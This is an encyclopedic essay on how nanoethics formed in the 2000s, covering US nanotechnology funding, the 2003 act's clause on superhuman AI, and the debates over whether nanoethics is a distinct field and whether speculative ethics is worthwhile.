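# Nanoethics as a precedent for the formation of AI ethics

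## How nanotechnology funding created a demand for ethics

Nanoethics is the study of the ethical and social questions raised by nanotechnology, the making and use of materials and devices at the scale of roughly 1 to 100 billionths of a metre. At that scale, some materials are stronger, conduct electricity better, or react more readily with other chemicals than they do in bulk. Nanoethics developed in the 2000s, chiefly in the United States and Europe. By 2007 it had a journal, *NanoEthics*, and a substantial edited volume, and critics soon complained that nanoethicists spent their time on remote futures. The field matters to the history of AI ethics because it is a recent case of an ethical field forming while most of a technology's promised products were still years away, and because the American law that gave it official standing lists superhuman artificial intelligence among the concerns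 to consider.

### Drexler's machines and the materials in the laboratory

The usual story begins in 1959, when the physicist Richard Feynman suggested in a lecture that people might one day arrange atoms one by one. Eric Drexler, an MIT-trained engineer, extended this idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). He described what is now called molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines called "assemblers" would bond molecules into gears, motors and casings, and so build almost anything a person could design, including more assemblers. For nearly fifteen years the idea appeared mostly in science fiction. Bennett and Sarewitz (2005), two science policy scholars who tell this story in *Too Little, Too Late?*, count at least 37 novels with nanotechnological futures between 1985 and 2000.

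In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, published an essay in *Wired* called "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us". He argued that, unlike a bomb, which goes off once, robots, engineered organisms and nanoscale machines could copy themselves, so one that escaped control could become many. The nanotechnology version of this fear is called "grey goo", a phrase from Drexler's book for tiny replicating robots that outcompete living things for resources. Drexler had thought the danger manageable, but Joy disagreed and proposed "relinquishment", which meant giving up certain lines of research altogether.

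Nobody was making self-replicating machines. Laboratories had produced new carbon molecules (the spherical "buckyballs" of 1985), and in 1990 IBM scientists had arranged individual xenon atoms into the company's logo. As late as 2015, the Congressional Research Service's *The National Nanotechnology Initiative* described most nanotechnology products on sale as incremental improvements, such as stain-resistant clothing, clear sunscreen, lighter car parts and faster processors. Some nanomaterials were in use before the term existed. *The larger world of nano* (Mody 2008) gives the example of carbon black, a nanoparticle used in tyres and industrial crayons, which Binney and Smith manufactured before it introduced Crayola crayons in 1903. Such materials do not replicate, but they may be toxic, and that is worth investigating.

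The promoters of nanotechnology encouraged high expectations. The National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI), the US federal programme that coordinates research funding in the field, began in 2000 with $270 million and a brochure predicting a greater total effect on society than the silicon chip. At the same time, its director, Mihail Roco, and the Nobel laureate Richard Smalley were strongly hostile to Drexler's ideas. Bennett and Sarewitz suspect that the hostility was not only about chemistry. They suggest that scientists insisted uncontrolled replication was impossible because, if it were possible, there would be a good case for stopping some research, which scientists could not accept. They present this explanation as a guess. Still, the promoters' position was awkward to hold in public, since they were asking people to believe in a revolution while disregarding the most revolutionary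 scenarios.

### The genome model and the fear of another crop war

The NNI's planners had a model for their promise to study the social side of their programme. The Human Genome Project, which set out to read the whole of human DNA, had funded research on its own ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI). James Watson, the project's first American head, recommended spending 3–5 per cent of the budget on this research, and Bennett and Sarewitz report that the law set the share at 5 per cent. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan called ELSI a full employment act for bioethics. According to the blog post *Nanoethics* on Bioethics Today, the genome institute had spent $125 million on it by 2003.

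In practice, ELSI gave grants to academics who worked apart from the geneticists, under separate administration, and had no formal way to get their findings to the people who set the scientific agenda. They also did not address which research should be done at all. Bennett and Sarewitz observe that neither the geneticists nor the bioethicists tried to change the arrangement, because it protected the autonomy of both. Yet nanotechnology's backers thought well of ELSI. The historian Mody says they credited it with heading off public fears, such as the suspicion that the genome project was a cover for eugenics. For anyone who wanted to keep the public calm, the programme's lack of power over the science was hardly a defect.

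The best-known plea for more nanoethics rested on a similar worry about the public. In "Mind the gap", published in the journal *Nanotechnology* in 2003, the Toronto bioethicists Anisa Mnyusiwalla, Abdallah Daar and Peter Singer (not the Princeton philosopher) argued that ethics was lagging behind the rapidly advancing science. The ETC Group, an activist organisation that had fought genetically modified crops, was already calling for a moratorium on nanomaterials. Mnyusiwalla and her colleagues warned that if researchers did not close the gap quickly, the public might turn against nanotechnology as much of Europe had turned against those crops. As evidence of neglect, they reported that the NNI had allocated $16–28 million to societal implications in 2001 but less than half of it had been spent, and that the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of basic research outside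 medicine, had funded no social science projects on the subject.

The money may have gone unspent because officials did not care much about the work, or because few scholars were ready to do it. Bennett and Sarewitz supply evidence for the second explanation. They searched the social science and humanities indexes and found almost no academic interest in nanotechnology during the 1990s. Scholars of science and society engaged with it only once federal grants appeared, from about 2001. Bennett and Sarewitz conclude that a federal funding commitment created the field, which "did not arise in response to the societal challenges" of nanotechnology. That seems right about the academics, and it is candid, since their own research consortium at Arizona State University was soon to house one of the largest grants. It fits the concern itself less well, because Joy, the ETC Group and the novelists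 had raised it without needing a grant.

Mody counts the fear of another crop war among the "folk theories" of nanotechnology, the sociologist Arie Rip's term for beliefs that practitioners hold without much evidence. He argues that opposition to modified crops had more to do with distrust of corporations and regulators than with toxicology. He also cites a 2007 survey of 1,015 American adults and 363 nanoscientists. The public was less likely than the scientists to expect new health problems from nanoparticles (20 per cent against 30) but more likely to fear job losses (38 per cent against 6). Even people who knew of *Prey*, Michael Crichton's 2002 thriller about runaway nanotechnology, tended to view the technology more favourably. The argument for ethics as insurance against a backlash therefore rested on an untested analogy with modified crops, though other arguments for ethics could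 be made without it.

### The 2003 act

In the spring of 2003, the US House Committee on Science heard testimony on the matter from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, Christine Peterson of Drexler's Foresight Institute, and Langdon Winner, a political theorist of technology. In testimony quoted by Bioethics Today, Winner advised the committee not to pass a "Nanoethicist Full Employment Act". He said that people who study the ethics of new technologies drift towards comfortable questions, and that bioethicists in particular rarely say no.

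President George W. Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) on 3 December of that year. It authorised $3.7 billion over four years and set out eleven activities for the federal programme. The tenth, section 2(b)(10), is the ethics clause. It requires the programme to ensure that ethical, legal, environmental and other societal concerns "are considered during the development of nanotechnology", and it names two of them: the use of nanotechnology to enhance human intelligence, and its use in developing "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity". Four means follow:

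- a research programme to identify societal concerns, with wide circulation of the results;
- activities on those concerns at every interdisciplinary nanotechnology centre that the programme funds;
- integration of the societal research with the laboratory research, "insofar as possible";
- regular public discussions, through citizens' panels and similar events.

Other sections require the annual budget report to show what agencies spend on these concerns and an advisory panel to judge whether the programme addresses them adequately. Section 9 provides for a national centre to study them. Section 5(c) orders a one-time study by the National Research Council, the research arm of the US National Academies, on whether responsible development needs standards or guidelines. The topics listed for the study are self-replicating machines, their release into nature, encryption, defensive technologies,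 the enhancement of human intelligence, and the use of nanotechnology in developing artificial intelligence. Apart from encryption, these are Joy's worries. The list is open-ended, but it does not include the toxicity of the nanomaterials then in production.

Fisher and Mahajan (2006), in *Contradictory intent?*, offer two readings of why a nanotechnology statute mentions superhuman AI. The generous one is that the clause is precautionary, because the danger is very uncertain but so serious that researchers should keep it in mind. The cynical one is that the clause is an empty concession to popular fears, meant to lull the people who hold them. Bennett and Sarewitz, who talked to the congressional staff who drafted the bill, attribute the AI language to the concerns of a single representative. Science bills usually pass by unanimous consent, so any one disgruntled member can block them, and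 drafters accommodate minority views. If that is correct, the clause is poor evidence that Congress as a whole had a considered opinion about AI.

The Council responded with *A Matter of Size* (2006), some months after the statutory deadline. The report's official description lists the economic impact of nanotechnology, American standing against foreign competitors, the state of responsible development, and the feasibility of molecular self-assembly, on which Congress had ordered a separate study. Artificial intelligence, which the act had put under responsible development, does not appear in that description. The Council classed theoretical studies of molecular manufacturing, Drexler's subject, as "visionary engineering analysis" and recommended experiments to test the abstract models. The Foresight Institute presented this as encouragement in *national academies nanotechnology report calls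 for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*. The passage it quotes also includes the remark that there appeared to be no verifiable experiments to support predictions of how reliable such manufacturing would be.

Fisher and Mahajan's larger point is that the act as a whole appears to prescribe "both hastiness and reflection". Nothing in it settles which should take priority. They sort the eleven activities into seven that are scientific or technical, three that concern economic competition, and the ethics clause. One of the economic activities is "accelerating the deployment and application" of nanotechnology in the private sector. They see behind it the traditional model of research policy, in which benefits flow from the laboratory more or less automatically and markets or regulators repair any harm afterwards. The ethics clause, and above all its requirement for integration, belongs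 to another model, in which societal concerns shape a technology while engineers are still designing it. They knew of no earlier federal programme that had gone so far.

Whether this is a contradiction depends on the purpose of the reflection. Six days after the signing, Philip Bond, the Commerce Department's undersecretary for technology, said that the government should deal with legitimate ethical issues early "as a business proposition". Someone who sees ethics as a way to make adoption easier can accept both speed and reflection. The two conflict only where reflection might delay or stop a product, and Fisher and Mahajan grant that the text leaves open whether the ethics clause serves American leadership or is an end in itself. The House Science Committee defeated an amendment that would have reserved at least five per cent of the programme's money for research on societal and ethical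 implications, which gives some idea of the priorities.

### Where the money went

Spending on research into nanotechnology's social implications stayed small because no share of the funding was reserved for it. Bennett and Sarewitz estimate that NSF spent about $10 million on it over the NNI's first four years, less than 0.4 per cent of the $2.7 billion in federal nanotechnology spending. In August 2004 NSF responded to the act by inviting bids for a national centre. Senate staff had pressed for one partly because they thought the University of South Carolina, in the home state of the commerce committee's senior Democrat, would be well placed to win it.

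NSF divided a five-year, $14.3 million award among four universities, according to Physics Today's *NSF centers to study societal impact of nanotechnology* (2006). Arizona State received $6.2 million and the University of California, Santa Barbara, received $5 million, each for a centre. Harvard received $1.7 million for a database of nanoscientists, their research and patents, and South Carolina received $1.4 million to study images of nanotechnology and changes in scientific practice. The work at the two centres was mainly social science. David Guston, a political scientist, led the Arizona centre, which aimed to develop a new way of governing emerging technologies. The Santa Barbara groups studied the history of the field, the public's perception of risk, and the course of technological development. The demand was for ethics in a broad sense, and moral philosophy was a small part of the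 funded work.

In 2010 NSF renewed both centres for five years. Arizona State received $6.5 million, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded $6.5M to study nanotechnology, society*, and Santa Barbara received almost $6.1 million, according to UC Santa Barbara's *UCSB To Receive $6 Million Renewal Grant*. The original call had offered five years of funding and one possible extension, so it allowed no further renewal. Santa Barbara's grant ran through 2015, and Arizona State's ended at about the same time. The network and the renewals together came to about $27 million over a decade in which the NNI was spending well over a billion dollars a year.

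Official totals look much higher. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's archived page *NNI Budget* puts investment in "education and in research on ethical, legal, and other societal dimensions" at more than $350 million since 2005, and total NNI investment at almost $18 billion since 2001, including the request for 2012. If the roughly $2.8 billion that Fisher and Mahajan show for 2001–2004 is left out so that the periods match, the share is about 2.3 per cent. But "education" includes school programmes, museum exhibits and workforce training, and the page gives no separate figure for ethics. Mody reported in 2008 that about 4 per cent of federal nanotechnology money went to ELSI, education and outreach together. This was ten times the share that Bennett and Sarewitz had found for social research alone, because it covered the same broad mix of activities. Agencies' own labels may also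 be unreliable. Mody cites an inventory by the Woodrow Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, which found that the NNI had overstated its 2006 spending on health and safety research by $55 million out of $68 million.

The NNI has outlived the centres, though its future form is in doubt. The 2003 act's spending authorisations ran out after 2008, and Congress never comprehensively renewed them. The President's council of science advisers, PCAST (2023), recommended ending or substantially revising the act because it considered the field mature. The National Academies' 2025 review proposed turning the initiative into a "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure", centred on laboratories and instruments. According to the latest accounts, in the National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), agencies spent $2.25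 billion on nanotechnology in 2024, including $53.9 million on "responsible development", a category that combines safety research with ELSI. For 2026 the President requested $1.45 billion, including $15.5 million for responsible development. Congress set that year's actual science appropriations in a law that the House Appropriations Committee's *Advancing American Strength* (2026) announced in January 2026.

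Nearly all the supplement's examples of responsible development concern toxicology and exposure: plastic particles in human tissue, fumes from 3D printers, and wildfire smoke. Work on public opinion of nanotechnology in food is a rare exception. The supplement often mentions artificial intelligence as one of the industries that nanoscale hardware will help to advance.

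## How nanoethics became a field and defended its existence

James Moor of Dartmouth College and John Weckert of Charles Sturt University in Australia, two specialists in the ethics of computing, adopted the word "nanoethics" before the federal centres existed. They lectured on the subject in Darmstadt in 2003 and the next year published "Nanoethics: Assessing the Nanoscale from an Ethical Point of View", a chapter whose main examples were privacy, greatly lengthened lives and runaway nanobots. They thought nobody could settle the ethics before the research began, because nobody yet knew where it would lead, and that ethicists who waited for the products might be too late to prevent harm. They wanted ethicists to work continually alongside the science and revise their judgements as the facts came in.

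### A book, a journal and a hundred papers

In August 2007, Moor, Weckert and the philosophers Fritz Allhoff and Patrick Lin published *Nanoethics: The Ethical and Social Implications of Nanotechnology*. Lin told Nanowerk (2007), a nanotechnology news site, that no authoritative introduction had existed until then. He added that any new technology seems either to create new problems or to give existing debates "a new dimension". Much of the later argument concerned this distinction.

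The volume had 26 chapters in seven parts, and the publisher's description counts forty contributors. Mihail Roco, a chief architect of the NNI, wrote the foreword. The opening parts reprint Bill Joy's essay and Ray Kurzweil's testimony to Congress, and trace the origins of the federal programme. Later parts cover preparation for a possible technological revolution, health and the environment, democracy and policy, and effects on privacy, warfare, schools and poor countries. The last part, "The Distant Future?", covers self-replicating factories, space, artificial minds and life extension. One of the four chapters on health and the environment discusses risk in general, and the other three discuss nanomedicine and human enhancement.

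Robert (2008), in *Review of Nanoethics*, called the collection useful but uneven, and thought its division between near and distant issues contrived. He was a member of the Arizona State centre and disclosed a connection with one of the chapters. His main complaint was that many chapters had few references, so readers would not learn how the topics connected with existing work in ethics and science policy. This omission was awkward because critics suspected the field of relabelling old questions.

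Springer launched the journal *NanoEthics* in the same year, with Weckert as editor-in-chief and the subtitle "Ethics for Technologies that Converge at the Nanoscale". Weckert was open about the field's doubtful standing. In Springer's launch notice, he listed "the uncertainties about nanoethics" among the journal's topics, and in his first editorial he admitted it was "not clear that the issues will be new in any interesting sense" (quoted in Adam Keiper, *Nanoethics as a Discipline?*, The New Atlantis, 2007).

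The literature still grew quickly. Six years after Mnyusiwalla and her colleagues complained of a shortage of serious publications, Nordmann and Rip (2009), in *Mind the gap revisited*, counted at least ten books and more than 100 papers and reports, besides the journal and various research networks. They thought this level of activity set nanotechnology apart from nuclear power, information technology and even biotechnology at comparable stages. The count includes social research as well as ethics. It does not measure quality, and Keiper found much of the writing redundant.

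### The uniqueness argument

Early on, the title of Chris MacDonald's *Nanotech is Novel; the Ethical Issues Are Not* put the main objection in a single line. Spelled out, the argument runs:

1. A field of ethics needs moral issues that only its own technology raises.
2. Nanotechnology raises no such issues.
3. Therefore nanoethics is not a field of its own.

The argument is valid, so a defender of the field has to reject one of the premises.

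Sensors are a good test of premise 2. A radio-frequency identification tag is a small circuit with an antenna, and by 2007 businesses were already using such tags to track goods. In *On the Autonomy and Justification of Nanoethics*, Allhoff (2007) expected the tags to become too small to see. That would make secret tracking worse, since people can't object to a tag they don't know they are carrying, but it wouldn't make it a new kind of wrong. We would want to know who reads an invisible tag, who agreed to it and whether the gain in security justifies the loss of privacy, and we would ask the same about a visible tag or a wiretap. Allhoff himself draws a comparison with the Patriot Act, the 2001 law that widened the US government's powers to intercept communications. The ethics of surveillance therefore seems to cover nanoscale sensors.

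Allhoff treats the other standard topics the same way. He compares the toxicity of nanoparticles with that of asbestos, unequal access to nanotechnology with unequal access to genetic interventions, and the side effects of nanomedicine with those of chemotherapy. He accepts that new facts matter. The safety data sheets for carbon nanotubes and buckyballs were then identical to the sheet for graphite, although the three materials have very different properties. That was a serious gap, but toxicologists could fill it without a new moral principle. However, Allhoff's standard for novelty is so high that hardly any technology could raise a new ethical issue. In his view, even doubling human life expectancy would not raise one, because happiness and autonomy would still matter as before.

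A defender might grant all this but reply that nanotechnology will enlarge the old problems so much that the old principles will no longer be adequate. Allhoff responds by comparing the size of past improvements. The world record for the mile fell by about 12 per cent between 1913 and 1999, which nobody calls a revolution. The number of transistors on an Intel processor rose from 2,300 in 1971 to 1.7 billion in 2007, which clearly was one. Some nanotube materials were 250 times as strong as steel at a tenth of the weight, an improvement he places far below that of processors. He doubts that anyone could say what to measure for grander promises, such as a transformed human condition. The comparison is not entirely convincing, since a small physical change can matter a great deal morally, as when a tag shrinks just enough to become invisible. Still, it is fair to ask people who announce a revolution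 what quantity will change, and by how much.

Premise 1 is the weaker of the two. Allhoff finds plausible candidates for the special subject matter of other fields: the vulnerability of the sick in medical ethics, executives' duties to shareholders in business ethics, the limits of cost-benefit analysis in environmental ethics, and the nature of personhood in neuroethics. But he doubts that any of these claims holds up in the end. If he is right, premise 1 would rule out medical ethics as a field along with nanoethics, which few people who use the argument want. A search for unique issues also distorts the agenda, because grey goo easily qualifies as unique but poisonous particles and distrust of manufacturers do not.

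Allhoff's solution is to distinguish two kinds of justification. A field has a "metaphysical" justification if some moral feature belongs to it alone, or nearly so, and a "pragmatic" one if studying the subject is worthwhile in the circumstances. He finds only a pragmatic justification for nanoethics, because nanotechnology will affect people's well-being, liberty and fair treatment, and somebody should examine it. This is a sensible case for paying ethical attention to nanotechnology, but it concedes a great deal. Allhoff, who had co-edited the field's main anthology that same year, says outright that the work does not require an autonomous branch of ethics.

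Robert McGinn, who taught the ethics of engineering at Stanford, later took a similar position. He recommended presuming, until someone shows otherwise, that the ethical issues of nanotechnology are old ones arising in a new technology. He thought nanotechnology differed ethically from other technical fields in some respects, but did not raise a new kind of issue. He wanted to replace the word "nanoethics" with "ethical issues related to nanotechnology in society", but this clumsy phrase did not catch on.

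The German philosopher of technology Armin Grunwald was harder on the field's defenders. Ferrari (2010), in *Developments in the Debate on Nanoethics*, reports four arguments that he collected for an autonomous nanoethics, all of which he judged biased:

- So much money has gone into nanoethics that it must have a subject.
- A field does not have to study anything completely new or different.
- Nanotechnology grew out of several converging sciences, so nanoethics can grow out of several converging branches of ethics.
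- Many of the issues are old, but they have newly challenging dimensions.

The argument from money is bad, since Bennett and Sarewitz had shown that the grants came before the scholarly interest. The point about novelty is a fair reply to premise 1, but it shows only that a field doesn't need unique issues, not that this one is worth having. The argument from convergence is weak, because ethicists from different branches can collaborate without founding a new branch. The appeal to new dimensions is the most promising of the four, but its defenders would have to support it case by case, as with the invisible tag. According to Ferrari, Grunwald still wanted ethicists to assess the visions that nanotechnology's promoters were circulating, because visions have real consequences even when they are speculative.

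The definition of nanotechnology made all these positions harder to defend. Allhoff observes that nanoethics can be no more coherent than nanotechnology itself, and that the upper limit of 100 nanometres is a convention. Ferrari, citing the philosopher of chemistry Joachim Schummer, notes that nearly every experimental science now deals with objects structured at that scale. A range of sizes is unlikely to create moral problems of its own, which may be the simplest explanation of why so few people could find any.

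### NEST-ethics

Tsjalling Swierstra and Arie Rip, two Dutch scholars of technology and society, published "Nano-ethics as NEST-ethics" in the first issue of *NanoEthics*. They argued that debates about any new and emerging science and technology (NEST) draw on a common stock of moral arguments, and that each argument tends to provoke a familiar reply.

In one of these exchanges, about moral habituation, promoters answer an objection by predicting that people will get used to the technology, as they got used to earlier ones that had shocked them. Opponents may accept the prediction but argue that this loss of concern is itself the moral corruption to worry about, and that the first step puts everyone on a slippery slope. In another exchange, about fairness, critics warn that the rich will get the technology first and pull further ahead, and promoters reply that prices will fall and the benefits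 will trickle down. Keiper, a less sympathetic observer, also noticed that the "digital divide" of the 1990s had come back as the "nano-divide".

Swierstra and Rip accepted that nanotechnology raises some specific issues because of its small scale and the delegation of decisions to smart devices. But if they are right about the rest, it makes more sense to study emerging technology in general. Somebody who had followed the dispute over genetically modified crops could have predicted much of the one over nanotechnology. Knowing that arguments recur is useful, but a recurring argument can still be correct. For example, the rich may really pull ahead this time, and only evidence about the particular technology can settle that.

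### Keiper's objection and the replies

Keiper, the editor of *The New Atlantis*, an American journal of technology and society, was more troubled by the field's timing than by its lack of unique issues. Bioethics began in earnest in the 1960s, when medicine was already ancient and modern biotechnology had been advancing for decades. It applied old methods to practices that people could observe. Nanoethics, by contrast, studied "a science still aborning". Existing nanomaterials raised a narrow set of familiar concerns, chiefly about safety, which Keiper agreed needed research. The more exotic questions depended on machines that might prove impossible. Combined with the uniqueness argument, this leaves nanoethics to choose between familiar problems and new ones that may never arise.

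The summer 2007 issue of The New Atlantis carried three letters in reply. Patrick Lin signed his letter alone, but he was in effect writing for the field's founders, and he called the longer version he posted on the website Nanotechnology Now that September "our reply". He doubted that it was fair to judge nanoethics by the standard of bioethics, since the two fields were so different. He said nanotechnology was "costing money, making money, and enabling new products", so there was something to study whatever philosophers thought of its definition. He also thought that ethicists had almost no chance of starting at exactly the right time, and that starting early was much better than starting late. People had been unprepared for the backlash against modified crops, the bans that followed the cloning of Dolly the sheep, and the disputes over privacy on the internet. Like Moor and Weckert, he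 wanted ethical work to proceed continually as the technology developed.

Lin compared this preparation to planning against terrorism, which governments do without knowing where the next attack will come. The comparison makes his case look stronger than it is, because governments could study many past attacks, while nobody had an example of molecular manufacturing to study. His argument is stronger for products close to market, since ethicists can learn something about them before they are widely sold.

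The historians Cyrus Mody, Patrick McCray and Jody Roberts argued that nanoethics was not premature, because the industries that make up nanotechnology were old. Microelectronics, whose transistors were reaching the nanoscale, had existed for more than half a century. It had pioneered moving work overseas and was responsible for 29 sites in one Californian county on the federal list of toxic clean-ups, yet no body of professional ethicists had ever examined it. This argument counters the charge of prematurity but weakens the field's claim to a distinct identity, since pollution from chip factories is a problem whether or not anyone calls it nanotechnology. Keiper made much the same objection, that a broad enough definition can implicate any industry. He added that officials had dealt with these matters for years without full-time ethicists.

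The third correspondent, Rosalyn Berne of the University of Virginia, thought the worst an early nanoethics could do was have little or no effect. Keiper disagreed, arguing that bad forecasts could lead to policies that held back useful applications or encouraged harmful ones. He asked whether the world would be better if universities had housed automobile ethicists in 1900, "perhaps with their own journal *CarEthics*". He meant the answer to be no, but that is not obvious. Cars went on to kill a great many people and reshape cities, and some early thought about either would have been welcome. However, an ethicist in 1900 might well have studied how cars frightened horses instead.

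### The journal after Weckert

*NanoEthics* outlasted the dispute by widening its subject. Christopher Coenen, a technology assessment researcher in Karlsruhe, gradually took over from Weckert as editor-in-chief around 2013, and credited that year's issues largely to his predecessor. The journal later changed its subtitle to "Studies of New and Emerging Technologies", which is close to Swierstra and Rip's phrase. As of June 2025, its Springer page described it as a journal of science and technology studies, listed biotechnology, neurotechnology and information technology alongside nanotechnology, and welcomed work on relations between art and science.

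The journal is now open access and has absorbed another periodical, *Life Sciences, Society and Policy*, which continues as a collection within it. Springer's page for the journal still includes the original subtitle and a statement that the journal will focus on nanotechnology research and development.

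## The dispute over speculative ethics

Keiper thought nanoethicists had started too soon. Alfred Nordmann, a philosopher and historian of science in Darmstadt, thought many of them were also reasoning badly. In *If and Then*, published in the first volume of the field's own journal, Nordmann (2007) called this reasoning "speculative ethics". His main example was the debate on human enhancement, meaning the removal of human limits through new senses, faster minds or endless life. He excluded glasses, cosmetic surgery and Viagra because they already exist and leave people as limited as before. He criticised opponents of enhancement as well as enthusiasts, because a long argument against immortality also treats it as something on its way.

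### From "if" to "then"

What Nordmann called an if-and-then begins with a technology that is merely possible and ends with a consequence that seems to need attention now. His examples include these:

- If molecular manufacturing is achievable within 20 to 50 years, we need to prepare for global abundance and reorganise the economy.
- If machines become more and more able to act on their own, we need to change criminal law to hold them responsible.
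- If science can extend life indefinitely, anyone who objects to the research is letting people die.

A conditional of this kind may be true. Molecular manufacturing might well upset the economy if it arrived. But to conclude that we should prepare now, we would also have to know that the technology is likely enough to be worth the trouble and that we can't safely wait. A speaker who argues by if-and-then skips the question of likelihood, and by the end of the sentence is treating the technology as certain.

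This is a mistake, though few people make it as plainly as Nordmann suggests. He quotes Aubrey de Grey, a campaigner against ageing, who saw no difference between preventing death through medicine and preventing it by defeating ageing. That falls well short of accusing sceptics of complicity in murder. A US government brochure from 1999 is a better example. It first mentions "the claim" that nanobiology will lengthen lives, and then states that longer lives "will mean more people on Earth".

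Nordmann also objected to arguments that make radical enhancement look ordinary. The bioethicist Arthur Caplan had said that agriculture, plumbing and clothes were all attempts to transcend human nature. Nordmann replied that plumbing makes the world easier for limited people to live in but doesn't remove their limits. He was less fair to the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord, who suspected that much resistance to enhancement came from an unreasoned preference for the status quo. They argued that people who oppose both raising and lowering human intelligence should explain why the present level is best. Nordmann complained that this put the burden of proof on those who decline to prepare for an unknowable future. But Bostrom and Ord were asking whether enhancement would be good, which one can answer without believing that it is coming.

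### What remote questions displace

Nordmann's second objection was that ethical concern is "a scarce resource", so time spent on a remote future is taken away from present issues. One issue he considered neglected was deep-brain stimulation, in which surgeons implant electrodes that send current into the brain. Switching on the current can return people with tremors or severe depression to a nearly normal life, but it can also change their moods. Nordmann thought the technique raised the prospect of remote-controlled humans more seriously than any imagined mind-machine link.

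In 2009 Nordmann and Rip extended this criticism to the whole field. "Mind the gap" had argued that there was too little ethics, but they saw a "new gap" because most nanoethics had become too futuristic. The editors of the 2007 anthology had defended remote scenarios by arguing that raising an irrelevant worry does less harm than being unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that this ignores how such worries take attention from questions that may matter more. Debates about the privacy of thoughts, for example, assumed that linguistics, psychology and the philosophy of mind would advance as fast as sensors. Meanwhile nanoethicists mostly overlooked how deep-brain stimulation can affect a patient's personality, and paid little attention to remote monitoring, which was likely to change how doctors, patients and hospitals deal with one another.

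Nordmann and Rip plausibly explained the imbalance by arguing that ethical discussion makes a promised technology more credible, so its most visionary promoters are the first to ask for such discussion. But Nordmann and Rip gave no count of papers on either side, and the "new gap" rests on a few examples. The supply of ethical concern is also not fixed, since federal grants had drawn new scholars to the subject. The argument from scarcity works better for a single grant or a committee's agenda, where one topic does push out another.

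### Imagining a better human

The third, more philosophical objection is Nordmann's claim that we cannot, strictly speaking, imagine ourselves as something other than we are, so questions about transformed humans have no clear meaning. If somebody proposed to improve the species by producing more people like Gandhi and Martin Luther King, Nordmann saw no vantage point from which to judge whether humanity would be better off. He wondered whether these people would start beating one another up. Enhancement enthusiasts avoid the difficulty by treating a person as a machine with separate settings. They consider improvements to one trait at a time, such as strength or intelligence, but improving separate traits does not by itself make a life better.

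The objection that speculative ethics requires people to imagine being a different sort of creature is a good criticism of some writing on enhancement. As a general claim it goes too far, because people can understand and judge a particular change, such as losing the need for sleep, without imagining a whole new kind of human. The objection also does not apply to molecular manufacturing or intelligent machines, because thinking about them does not require this kind of imagination.

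### Judging the promise instead of the future

Nordmann wanted ethicists to ask why we should now accept a particular promise about the future, rather than what the future will bring. They would check how credible the promise is, whether the technology solves a problem that people acknowledge, and what the vision implies about people's present lives. *Against nanoethics*, a post by the physicist Richard Jones on the blog Soft Machines, gives a practical version of the programme. Nordmann wanted historians and statisticians to assess Ray Kurzweil's claims about exponential progress, and he endorsed a call for an academy report on whether molecular manufacturing was a real possibility. He also wanted scientists to publicly distinguish what the laws of physics allow from what engineers can build.

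He thought philosophers could keep using far-fetched cases to examine human nature, provided that nobody mistook them for forecasts. He accepted warnings about climate change because people had first checked that the trend was real. He also exempted scenarios that underlie currently funded research. If a biomedical programme treats human cells as factories with repairable machinery, ethicists can question that view without deciding whether tiny robots will ever carry out the repairs.

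Ethical work early in a technology's development cannot easily avoid speculation, however. Brey (2012), a philosopher of technology at Twente, pointed out that during basic research nobody may yet know what devices will result, so reflection on their consequences "may be wholly speculative". Moor and Weckert had wanted ethicists to begin at that stage. Under Nordmann's programme, ethicists could examine promises and funding choices at that point, but could say little about the products.

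### The replies

The philosopher Rebecca Roache answered Nordmann in *NanoEthics* in 2008, disputing the claim that attention to improbable futures is wasted. She called the issue of speculation a red herring and said ethicists should concentrate on whatever is most valuable, whether or not it is current or likely. She argued that some future possibilities would be very good or very bad, and that without ethical analysis we cannot tell which to pursue and which to avoid.

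Roache applied the same test to her own side. She objected that the precautionary rule Weckert and Moor had defended, which considers only "credible" threats, would miss some dangers that ordinary cost-benefit analysis would catch. A one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million lives, for example, deserves more attention than a one-in-ten chance of losing 1,000 lives, because the expected loss is 1,000 lives rather than 100.

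King, Whitaker and Jones (2011), in *Speculative Ethics*, sided with Nordmann against Roache. They asked which possibilities Roache wanted ethicists to consider. If ethicists should consider the ones that matter most, someone must first evaluate all of them, and there is no end to them. This is a practical difficulty more than a refutation, since ethicists can dismiss most ideas after a quick look. *Speculative Ethics* also warned against "doomsday arguments", which would prohibit anything with a non-zero chance of catastrophe. Any new chemical might conceivably destroy the ozone layer, and it would be ridiculous to ban chemistry for that reason. Roache's view does not require such a ban, because she would weigh the probability of a catastrophe along with its harm. The real problem with her view is that there may be no reliable probability to use for a technology nobody has built.

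Roache gave the example of a child trapped in a cave, whom we would try to rescue even if the attempt would probably fail. King and colleagues added children in other caves and concluded that a limited number of rescuers should go where they are most likely to succeed. That seems right if each cave holds one child. If one cave held a hundred, the rescuers might reasonably try it first despite worse odds, as Roache's position implies. Her example of bacteria resistant to every antibiotic worked less well, because resistance was already killing people and a remedy for the present problem would also help with the future one. King and colleagues conceded that speculation has a legitimate place, but kept a presumption in favour of current and imminent problems.

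They also gave evidence that reality checks can err by accepting predictions that turn out false or by rejecting ones that turn out true. In 1999 Francis Collins, who led the US genome institute, described a hypothetical patient in 2010 whose doctors would choose drugs using a battery of genetic tests, but medicine had not reached that point by then. Biologists, meanwhile, once thought it impossible to clone a mammal, which was later done.

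Grunwald proposed a different purpose for speculative work. Ethicists may speculate if they state what kind of knowledge supports each assumption about the future, but he would call the result "explorative philosophy", not applied ethics. Explorative philosophy studies what visions mean, what they imply about human beings, and how much anyone can know about them. Grunwald thus answers the charge that speculation is worthless but accepts much of the first objection, since exploratory work cannot justify a demand for action now. His proposal is close to the use of thought experiments that Nordmann had already allowed.

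Michelfelder's *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* (2011) also disputes the charge that speculative ethics is wasteful. Drawing on the history of environmental ethics, and looking mainly at computing, Michelfelder argued that speculation can bring out values people would otherwise ignore, suggest new ways to frame an issue, and raise questions that would otherwise go unasked. None of these benefits depends on the scenario coming true. But they must outweigh the benefits of spending the same hours on the ethics of deep-brain stimulation, and whether they do will vary from case to case.

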